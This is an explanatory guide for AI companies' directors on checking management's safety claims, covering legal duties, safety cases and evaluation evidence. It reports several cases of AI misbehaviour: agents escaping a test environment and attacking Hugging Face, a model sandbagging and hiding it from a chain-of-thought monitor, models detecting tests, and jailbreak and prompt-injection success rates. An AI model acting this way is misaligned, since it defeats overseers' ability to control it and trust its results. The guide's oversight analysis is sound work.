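# How an AI company's board can test what management tells it

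## Why does a board depend on what management tells it, and what must it check?

A board of directors is the group of people who oversee a company's executives and answer in law for that oversight. Directors appoint the chief executive, decide what that person earns, approve the company's largest commitments and can dismiss the chief executive when they lose confidence. They do not run the company day to day. Management does that: the chief executive and the other executives, who report to the board. Most directors are part-timers with careers elsewhere. (The word can mislead. OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release in 2022 and 2023, was an internal group of OpenAI and Microsoft staff, with no directors' duties.)

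A nonprofit's board oversees the officers but does not manage, and one of its most important jobs is to choose the chief executive and judge that person's work. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, gave this account to the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, Piedmont Exedra reported. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer, but this is the standard view. Directors, however, judge the chief executive largely on information that the chief executive supplies.

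At a company that builds frontier models (AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time), what management tells the board includes whether a new model is safe enough to release. If that information is wrong, the people harmed may never have dealt with the company.

### How executives shape what directors see

Directors learn about a company from the agenda, the board papers and the people they meet. The chair normally settles the agenda with the chief executive. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the chair, Daniela Amodei, is also an executive, serving as president, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. Executives write the board papers. A researcher's test log may run to thousands of lines; a team lead turns it into a report, a vice-president turns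 the report into a memo, and the board gets a slide. Caveats drop out along the way, even when everyone is honest. Directors mostly meet the staff whom executives bring to meetings, and an employee who wants to bypass a manager has to find a director and then face the consequences.

OpenAI's directors faced a harsher version of this in 2023. Natasha McCauley sat on the board that dismissed Altman that November, and she resigned after he returned. She testified that OpenAI's structure needed its leaders to keep the board informed, and added, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." The directors had full legal power over the chief executive, but by her account, which is one side of a bitter dispute, they could not be sure of the facts they needed to use it well.

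A bank's directors also depend on management, but they have long-established accounting standards, outside auditors who sign the accounts, and a regulator's examiners who read the same books. AI safety has nothing as mature. Helen Toner, another former OpenAI director, said in an interview in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026) that there is no settled science of how to develop AI safely and that all the companies are improvising. A director who reads that a model scored low on a test of dangerous abilities learns little without knowing how hard the testers tried to bring out those abilities, and few directors could judge that.

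The people who test the models also work for the managers who want to release them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over the group at OpenAI that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remains. Whichever account is right, management decides how such a team is organised, and so who produces the board's evidence. Management does not always find in its own favour. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because, its head of safety systems said, it "didn't quite meet the bar". A director can take some comfort from that, but management still set the bar and judged whether the model had met it.

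Sometimes staff who see evidence of a problem never report it to those above them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), which regards OpenAI's restructuring as a loss for the public, gathered the earlier signs from published accounts. In May a team at OpenAI noticed that agents in separate test environments were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On June 27 responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 agents crashed an internal server; OpenAI patched it and resumed the cyber evaluations three days later. The public does not know whether anyone told the directors responsible for safety about these events. Engineers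 make judgments like these every week without consulting a board, so a board that waits for management to bring it bad news may wait too long.

### Who can stop a release

OpenAI has two boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for the public benefit corporation it controls. The corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, runs the business. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the power to stop a release. Its members are directors, and its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

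The terms date from October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the SSC oversees safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. A contract between the two OpenAI entities gives it "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions in this area. It can require extra safeguards, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the model to be released. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes that mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

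These are strong powers, and the committee has used them. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that it had met no pushback. Its right to information is weaker than its right to say no. Kolter is not a member of the corporation's board, but he may attend all its meetings and receives whatever it regularly receives, plus any further safety material that management shares with it. If management doesn't tell that board about a failed test, Kolter won't learn of it through these observation rights either.

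The memorandum does let the nonprofit check for itself. The corporation must give it, without charge, the staff, models and research access it reasonably requires, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. It is unclear whether the SSC has used this right. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation, and the committee's members are part-time. At the time of that review, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. Paul Christiano, a researcher on keeping AI systems under human control, has since joined the nonprofit board and the SSC, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026).

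Anthropic, by contrast, put its safeguards into the process for selecting directors. Like OpenAI, it is a public benefit corporation, but its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It has no rule like OpenAI's that stops directors from considering money in safety decisions. Delaware law also gives directors wide latitude in balancing these interests, and only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue over how they do it.

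The company has five classes of shares, and its Class A shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including the election of non-Class T directors | None |
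| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | None |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust's single share elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Public shareholders cannot outvote the trust or the founders. The founders' share decides the other three seats, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder who stays has one vote on how to vote that share.

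Anthropic states that trustees advise the board and management on critical decisions, and that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Under the original design, trustees also had a right to advance notice of certain key actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). But they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that they can act only through the directors they elect and remove. A trustee who wants to stop the release of a model they think is dangerous must likewise persuade directors or replace them, and replacing them is slow compared with a launch schedule.

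Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), interprets the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. He also thinks the trustees look like a good governance body but less like a safety body. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq's rules would normally reserve that role for independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls a majority of the board's seats.

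The board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, is responsible for Google DeepMind, the laboratory inside Google that makes the Gemini models. The same directors also oversee search, advertising and cloud computing, so news of a model's risks has to pass through an extra layer of executives and compete with more business for the board's attention. No outside trust or nonprofit committee has its own say over a release. But as a large company that has long been publicly listed, Alphabet already has the audit and compliance departments that a young laboratory has to build.

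### What the law requires of directors

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's courts set most of the standard for their boards. Under the business judgment rule, the courts presume that directors made a decision on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that it served the company. Unless a plaintiff rebuts that presumption, judges leave the decision alone, however badly it turned out. Directors must therefore inform themselves before they decide, and they lose the presumption if most of them had a personal stake in the outcome.

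The standard example of a board failing to check what management tells it is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, approved its sale at a two-hour meeting, after a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive and without reading the merger agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent. Delaware's legislature soon allowed companies to shield directors from damages for this kind of carelessness, though not for bad faith, and most large companies do.

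Directors may also rely on others. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law fully protects a director who relies in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees and board committees. It also protects reliance on outside experts if the director reasonably believes the matter is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care. The section does not require directors to rerun a test or buy a second opinion. But it does not protect a director who has good reason to think the report is wrong, and in *Van Gorkom* the court wrote that reliance must be "good faith, not blind". Before relying on this protection, an AI company's directors might fairly ask how much competence anyone can claim on a question without settled science.

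The third duty is to try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing important information to directors. The Delaware Court of Chancery set out this duty in the 1996 *Caremark* case, about a health-care company that had paid heavily over illegal referral payments. Delaware's Supreme Court later confirmed that directors breach it if they make no such effort, or if they have a system and knowingly ignore the information it produces. Because the breach is one of bad faith, the shield against damages does not apply. A breach is also very hard to prove, and directors who sincerely built a system do not breach the duty just because the system missed a disaster.

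*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) strengthened the duty. Listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but according to the complaint, the board had no food-safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that executives briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court still let the case proceed, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream and the directors had to make their own effort to monitor it.

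Two years later the Court of Chancery applied this to Boeing, after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and management decided when and how to report on it. The court held that reports made at management's discretion did not amount to a board-level system for monitoring safety. It also allowed the claim that directors had ignored the warning sign of the first crash. The case settled for $237.5 million. Both courts decided only whether the plaintiffs could proceed, not whether anyone was liable.

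Going from aircraft safety at Boeing to model safety at an AI developer is a small step, but a court would have to take it. One obstacle is that judges apply *Caremark* most readily to breaches of law and have been reluctant to extend it to ordinary business risk. California has narrowed that gap with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety plan and keep to it, so breaking the plan can now mean breaking the law. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that he considers this a low bar, since a company only has to adopt a plan of its own choosing, communicate honestly about it and not violate it.

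Delaware law requires directors to check that information reaches them and to respond to warning signs. For the most part, it lets them decide whether to verify that the information is correct. A board with a safety committee, a schedule of reports, and minutes that record real questions has therefore probably met its legal duty, even if some of what management reported was untrue.

### The paperwork, and who checks it

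Many large organisations divide risk work according to the three lines model, which is promoted by the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. The first line is the people who run an activity and own its risks; at an AI developer, they are the teams that train models and build products. The second line sets limits and monitors them. It includes OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that judges whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The third line is the internal auditors, who check the other two and report to the board, so that directors have at least one source whose findings do not pass through the chief executive. Anthropic has previously described its own board as the third line. The description fits poorly, because directors without auditors under them have nobody to do the checking, and two of Anthropic's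 seven directors are executives.

Most of the evidence is in two documents, the safety policy and the system card. A safety policy sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it must do when it finds them. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, and OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. These policies center on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. A system card, published with a model, reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Management writes both documents, so a director who compares them is checking one management account against another. That can expose contradictions between the two, but it will not reveal a test that nobody ran.

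Directors of these companies hear five assertions again and again, and an executive can make any of them in good faith and be wrong.

1. The model is ready to release. The tests cover the dangers that somebody thought to look for, so a clean set of results can leave an honest executive confident about a model with a fault that no one has imagined.
2. Competitors leave no time for delay. Executives see their rivals' launches and seldom see the launches that rivals have quietly put off, so the race can look closer than it is.
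3. The safety policy was followed. The executive who settled what an unclear clause means will naturally find that the company complied with it.
4. Safety and commercial goals coincide. They often do, which makes it easy to miss the case where they part, and Anthropic's draft filing, as described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, both calls capability and safety "mutually reinforcing" and warns that its decisions may conflict with financial interests.
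5. The compute and revenue projections are sound. An executive who has watched revenue outrun every forecast has reason to trust the next one, but Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases on nine-month revenue of $33.24 billion, by The Tech Portal's figures, and most of those bills fall due in years that nobody has seen yet.

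## What makes an executive's assertion testable?

Financial auditors face a similar problem to directors, because they learn much of what they know from the managers whose accounts they are checking. A standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors in the United States, treats management's statements as evidence but "not a substitute" for the auditor's own procedures. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reports that inspectors still find auditors who responded to a risk of fraud only by asking about it. A director who only asks the chief executive to confirm that a model is safe makes the same mistake.

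An assertion is testable if a director can say in advance what evidence they would find if it were false, and someone can look for that evidence. "We take safety seriously" is not testable, because almost any set of facts is consistent with it.

### A procedure in six steps

1. Restate the assertion so that it could be false. "The model is trustworthy" rules out nothing in particular. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, would assess four sharper claims, which Mowshowitz lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). One is that OpenAI's models have not tried to work covertly against the company during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would refute it.
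2. Fix the scope. Write down the model version, the tools and safeguards that come with it, who will use it, and how long the assertion should hold. Outsiders currently can't confirm that the system an auditor examined is the one they are using, as Audrey Tang points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026). Directors can ask the company's engineers to match the version they tested with the version they will ship.
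3. Name the evidence that would refute it. Ask the executive which result would have led them to say no. An executive who can't think of one is expressing confidence in the team, perhaps rightly, but is not reporting a finding about the model.
4. Set the pass mark before the results arrive. Once people have seen a near miss, they find reasons to call it a pass. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman reported that the criteria for certifying a shuttle as ready to fly often grew gradually less strict. A board can put the pass mark in its minutes, with the date.
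5. Ask who produced the evidence and who gains from it. A team whose bonus depends on a launch may still be right, but the board should want a second source. Hiring an outsider doesn't settle the matter either: OpenAI will choose which of its staff Apollo may speak to, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports.
6. Look up how often similar assertions proved right. Management has probably called a model ready before. Find out how many of those releases needed an emergency fix, and how many past forecasts held (planners who start from such a record call it reference-class forecasting).

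### A survey of sixteen people

An assertion can have a clear scope and still have weak support. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. A model able to do researchers' jobs could speed up the development of dangerous technologies, including AI. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer show its limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

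METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this evidence in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. Sixteen people could all have chosen that answer while believing the chance was 40%, which is not very low.

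Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold, but five of them had at first given some other answer. Anthropic had contacted those five to clarify what they meant before it reported the result. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. But employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form, and Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. METR also found that one of the five never answered the question directly and that Anthropic had counted that person as a no. The survey's title also named the threshold, and the table with the key question was headed as a list of capabilities that "we" did not expect to see.

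METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own measurements of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. Directors should care about a weak method even when its conclusion is right, because a company that keeps the method will use it again on more capable models.

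METR proposed three easy fixes: an option for chances below 1%, more respondents and neutral wording. A director with no technical training could have asked for the first after reading the questionnaire, but not after seeing a slide that reported only the result.

### Taking "the model is safe to ship" apart

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The standard definition, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes, covers safety "for a given application in a given operating environment", so nobody can write a safety case for a model in general.

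A common layout separates claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the world, such as "this model cannot help a novice attack a power grid". Evidence is something people can inspect, such as a test result. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it is the part most often left out when test logs are written up for the board.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) sets out a template for the danger of cyberattacks. The claim that "the model is safe to ship" can be broken down in the same way, through decomposition and substitution. Decomposition splits a broad claim into narrower ones. For example, the model is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk from cyberattacks, from biological and chemical weapons, or from loss of human control. Substitution replaces an untestable claim with a testable one. Testers can't have a model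 attack a real power grid, so they give it practice systems to break into and compare its score with that of an apprentice in cybersecurity. Each step depends on a further assumption, which directors should examine most closely.

| Claim | What supports it | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is safe to ship | It poses no unacceptable risk in each area of danger | An area is missing from the list, or several small risks add up to a large one |
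| It poses no unacceptable cyber risk | It cannot give a technical non-expert an apprentice's skill in attacking infrastructure | Attackers invent a method that nobody considered |
| It cannot give a non-expert that skill | It scores no higher than an apprentice on practice tasks | The practice tasks are a poor guide to real attacks |
| It scores no higher than an apprentice | Test logs | The testers made little effort, or used a different version |

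The entries in the right-hand column are defeaters, reasons the argument may fail. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, for example that a novice has already used the model to break into a water company. An undermining defeater is a fault in the evidence, such as a model that recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. An undercutting defeater is a reason the conclusion does not follow even though the evidence is sound. METR found one in the Risk Report, pointing out that even if Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, it might speed that research up enough to be dangerous.

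Anthropic already sets out some of its reasoning this way. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, about the danger of the model acting against people's interests on its own initiative, makes numbered claims. One states what the company's assessment of the model's goals found, and another states that the model could not have undermined that assessment. In its March 2026 review, METR addressed a weakness in this reasoning, warning that the results might mean less if the model could tell when it was being tested. METR also noted some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed.

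Outsiders can find a lot wrong with even a careful safety case. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not do severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do such harm. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have these abilities.

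*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Stephen Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people working about a day a week over three months. The reviewers used two accidents to challenge the premise that an AI would need stealth to cause serious harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing faulty code that sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes. Neither accident involved stealth. In each, someone with access made a single bad change that ordinary controls failed to catch.

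The reviewers found that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack these abilities in real use. The tests also overlapped, so they provided less evidence than their number suggested. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to set their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. They praised the document as unusually explicit but could not tell whether anyone had used it in the decision to deploy the model.

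The most useful of these recommendations for directors is to ask the developer which parts of its case it considers weakest, ideally after forming their own view. Asking takes five minutes. Directors can also ask for the defeaters (possible objections to the case) that management has dismissed. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording each defeater's severity, the assumptions behind it and the reason for keeping or dropping it, and warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence scores to look rigorous.

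Most current safety cases rest on the claim that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) expect that claim to stop holding as models improve, so that developers will have to argue instead that a capable model will not cause unacceptable harm. A board would then have to judge whether safeguards hold up against people trying to get round them.

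A director can receive an excellent safety case and not understand it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, proposes checking whether the person deciding can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. For example, before a vote, a director might try to predict which conclusions would no longer hold if a particular test turned out to be worthless. The group has designed such checks but has not yet tried them on decision-makers.

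### How much is management's word worth?

Probability theory gives a way to measure how much an assertion should change a director's mind. The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates for any company. Suppose that 10% of new models have a flaw serious enough to rule out release. Management says "ready" for 95% of sound models and for 80% of flawed ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a flaw once management has said "ready" is

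(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.086

or about 8.6%, hardly lower than before anyone spoke. Now suppose that an independent test passes 90% of sound models and 30% of flawed ones. It is easiest to follow the effect by counting 10,000 imaginary models.

| What the board has heard | Flawed models that remain | Sound models that remain | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
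| Management says "ready" | 800 | 8,550 | 8.6% |
| The model passes the independent test | 300 | 8,100 | 3.6% |
| Both, with independent errors | 240 | 7,695 | 3.0% |
| Both, but the tester leans on management's tests | 560 | 7,695 | 6.8% |

How much the board learns from a good verdict depends on how often flawed models get it compared with sound ones. That ratio is 80% to 95%, or 0.84, for management's word and 30% to 90%, or 0.33, for the test. At a ratio of 1, the board learns nothing from the verdict, because it is equally likely whether the model is flawed or sound. If management said "ready" for 95% of flawed models too, the chance of a flaw would stay at exactly 10%, however sincere the executives were.

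The same arithmetic gives more weight to an executive who is willing to say no. When management in this example says "not ready", the chance of a flaw rises to about 31%. If management often says no to flawed models, its yes is also stronger evidence that a model has no flaw. A board should therefore ask when management last held back a model, and why.

The table's last row covers an outside tester who reuses management's tests. Those tests will probably miss the same flaws again, so in this row the flawed models that got past management pass the outside check 70% of the time instead of 30%. If the tester only reran the same tests and got the same results, every model that management had called ready would pass. The chance of a flaw would stay at 8.6%, because the second check would give the board no new evidence.

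No board knows these percentages for its own company. When Barrett and colleagues weighed Google DeepMind's tests, they asked the same question, whether each result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They didn't publish numbers because the estimates were too subjective and the tests overlapped too much. The two reviewers who made the estimates found that doing so made them examine the evidence from new angles, though the estimates themselves were not directly useful. A director can get much of the benefit by asking executives whether they would be saying the same thing if the model were flawed.

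### How reliable are confident executives?

Optimism bias is easy to confuse with overconfidence. Optimism bias is a tendency to forecast better results than the facts warrant. Overconfidence is a tendency to be too sure of a forecast, whether the forecast is good or bad, and so to draw too narrow a range around it.

The largest studies of executives mainly show overconfidence. In *Managerial miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from executives over ten years. Each forecast came with a range that should have contained the actual return 80% of the time, but the ranges did so only 36% of the time. Executives who were miscalibrated about the market were similarly miscalibrated about their own firms.

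*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) examined 14,800 one-year stock market forecasts made by chief financial officers over 12 years. Their central forecasts were unbiased, but their ranges were again far too narrow. The executives widened their ranges considerably after a miss, which suggests that they learn from their errors. These studies may understate the problem in a boardroom, because an executive who wants to launch a product has a reason to slant forecasts about it, and a finance chief has little reason to slant a forecast of the whole stock market.

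Experts can also be too optimistic about work they have just done. In a trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. Afterwards the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have changed since, but METR cited its experience with such trials when it doubted that Anthropic's staff could judge a model's limits in a survey.

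Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles. This is a single case, and engineers are sometimes wrong, but a board that had asked only management would have underestimated the risk by a factor of more than a thousand. Asking for the highest and lowest estimates among the people who did the work, and not just the agreed figure, would have exposed the gap.

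### What to test when directors cannot test everything

A track record helps least with catastrophes, because they are so rare. Suppose a company has released 20 models without one. Even if each release had carried a 14% risk of catastrophe, the company would have had about a one-in-twenty chance of avoiding one, so its record can't rule out a risk that no director would accept. The record also covers only older models, which are less capable than newer ones.

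Some of the best evidence about a model's safety comes only after its release, too late for the directors who have to approve it. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A limited release to a few customers can provide some of this evidence earlier. Near misses are also useful evidence, because they are common enough to count and each is a step toward something worse. Directors can ask how often agents left their test environment, how long staff took to notice, and whether safeguards or luck prevented damage.

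Time also limits what a board can test. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, and it covered only one argument about one model, with a single round of comments. A board could not review every assertion it hears that thoroughly.

It makes sense for a board to start with the assertions whose failure nobody could undo. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but once it publishes the model's files for anyone to download, it can't recall every copy. Goemans and colleagues say that a safety case for such a release may need more foresight. After those, directors should favour assertions where a bad result would change their vote. If the board would approve the launch whatever the test found, the test is a waste of money. Next come the assertions that management gains most from, because its word is least informative there. For everything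 else, a board can pick a few claims at random each year, as auditors do, and trace them back to the raw data. Management then can't know in advance which claims will be checked.

Directors shouldn't assume somebody else is doing this work. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in how the UK handles AI. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's August 2026 Risk Report. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so, and that the trustees should at least ask for one next time.

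## Is the model ready to release?

An executive who calls a model ready is making four claims, and three can be true while the fourth is false. Different people in the company hold the evidence for each claim, so a board does better to ask about each one separately.

| Claim | Evidence to request | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Testers measured the model's dangerous capabilities at full strength | Days of testing; the exact version tested; what testers did about refusals; how hard they tried | Someone who has run such tests, with a specialist in the danger itself, such as a virologist |
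| Safeguards hold against realistic misuse | Success rates after repeated attempts; the attacks that worked and what the company did about them | A security researcher who breaks such systems for a living |
| The model stays within its instructions | Failures sorted by severity; records of the worst ones; how often the model recognised a test | A researcher who studies model behavior, with a statistician for rare events |
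| The company can contain or reverse problems after release | Timed drills; who may stop the model at three in the morning; which harms a withdrawal cannot undo | An engineer who has handled serious outages or break-ins |

Directors should also ask for written dissent on all four. They can ask each person who led a test to write a few lines on whether they would release the model, and to send them to the directors without going through a manager.

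Most of the examples here come from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes many unflattering details about the model, so it is good practice material for a director.

### Did the testers see everything the model can do?

A test of dangerous abilities gives a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because a model that fails at a task today might manage it with better instructions, better tools or another day's work. Testers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to draw out a model's best performance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a commitment to elicitation among the features that developers' policies share.

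Refusals can produce a falsely low score too. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons. It set its warning mark at 80%, the score of a consensus of experts, and Astra scored 63%. But Astra had refused to answer many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI published both figures and treats Astra as High, the lower of its two capability thresholds, in biology and chemistry. A slide that said only "63%, below the mark" would have been accurate but badly misleading. A director doesn't need to know biology to ask how many of the wrong answers were refusals.

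A harder problem is sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide what it was doing. A second AI system monitored Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, which is different from sandbagging of its own accord, but OpenAI concluded that if the model did sandbag covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". So every low score on a test of dangerous abilities now depends on the assumption that the model was trying, and a board can ask what evidence supports that assumption.

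The time allowed for safety work also matters. OpenAI spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had completed its tests of catastrophic risk for GPT-4o in a single week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful. It published the system card in August, three months after releasing the model. As far as anyone knows, the hurry did no harm because GPT-4o had none of the abilities the tests were designed to detect, but the same hurry with a model like Astra could do serious harm.

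Outside testers still get little time. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, including two days of fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, could not complete some of its planned work on whether monitors can follow Astra's behavior. Apollo tested a "near-final" version, so a director might ask what changed afterwards. The most useful question to ask an outside tester is probably what they would have done with another month.

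### Will the safeguards hold when people attack them?

A jailbreak is a prompt written to trick a model into helping with something it should refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That sounds high, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 91.5% chance of refusal, the chance that the model refuses ten in a row would be

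0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.41

so there would be about a 59% chance that at least one gets through. This calculation is too simple in both directions. Attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one trick will often resist similar ones, while an attacker who learns from each refusal does better than one who guesses. The released product also has automated filters behind the model, which should stop some requests that the model lets through. The figure a board wants is therefore the success rate after many attempts, by people who adapt, with every safeguard switched on.

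Gray Swan, an outside security company, came close to this for a different kind of attack called prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read while working for someone else. Gray Swan used 1,810 such attacks and estimated that, with 15 attempts per scenario, they succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27% against its predecessor.

Safeguards also change after the vote. OpenAI expected its safeguards to sometimes slow or stop legitimate work at launch, causing more friction than it ultimately wanted, and it planned to adjust them and widen access. That is reasonable, but a board that approved a model with tight safeguards hasn't approved it with looser ones. The resolution can specify the settings it covers and require management to bring any significant loosening back to the directors.

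### Does the model do only what people asked?

To estimate how Astra would behave at work, OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and replayed the last step of each with Astra in a simulation. An automated monitor graded the model's behavior from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Severity 4 means the action seems to be part of a wider plan against the user's or company's interests. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model received any at severity 4.

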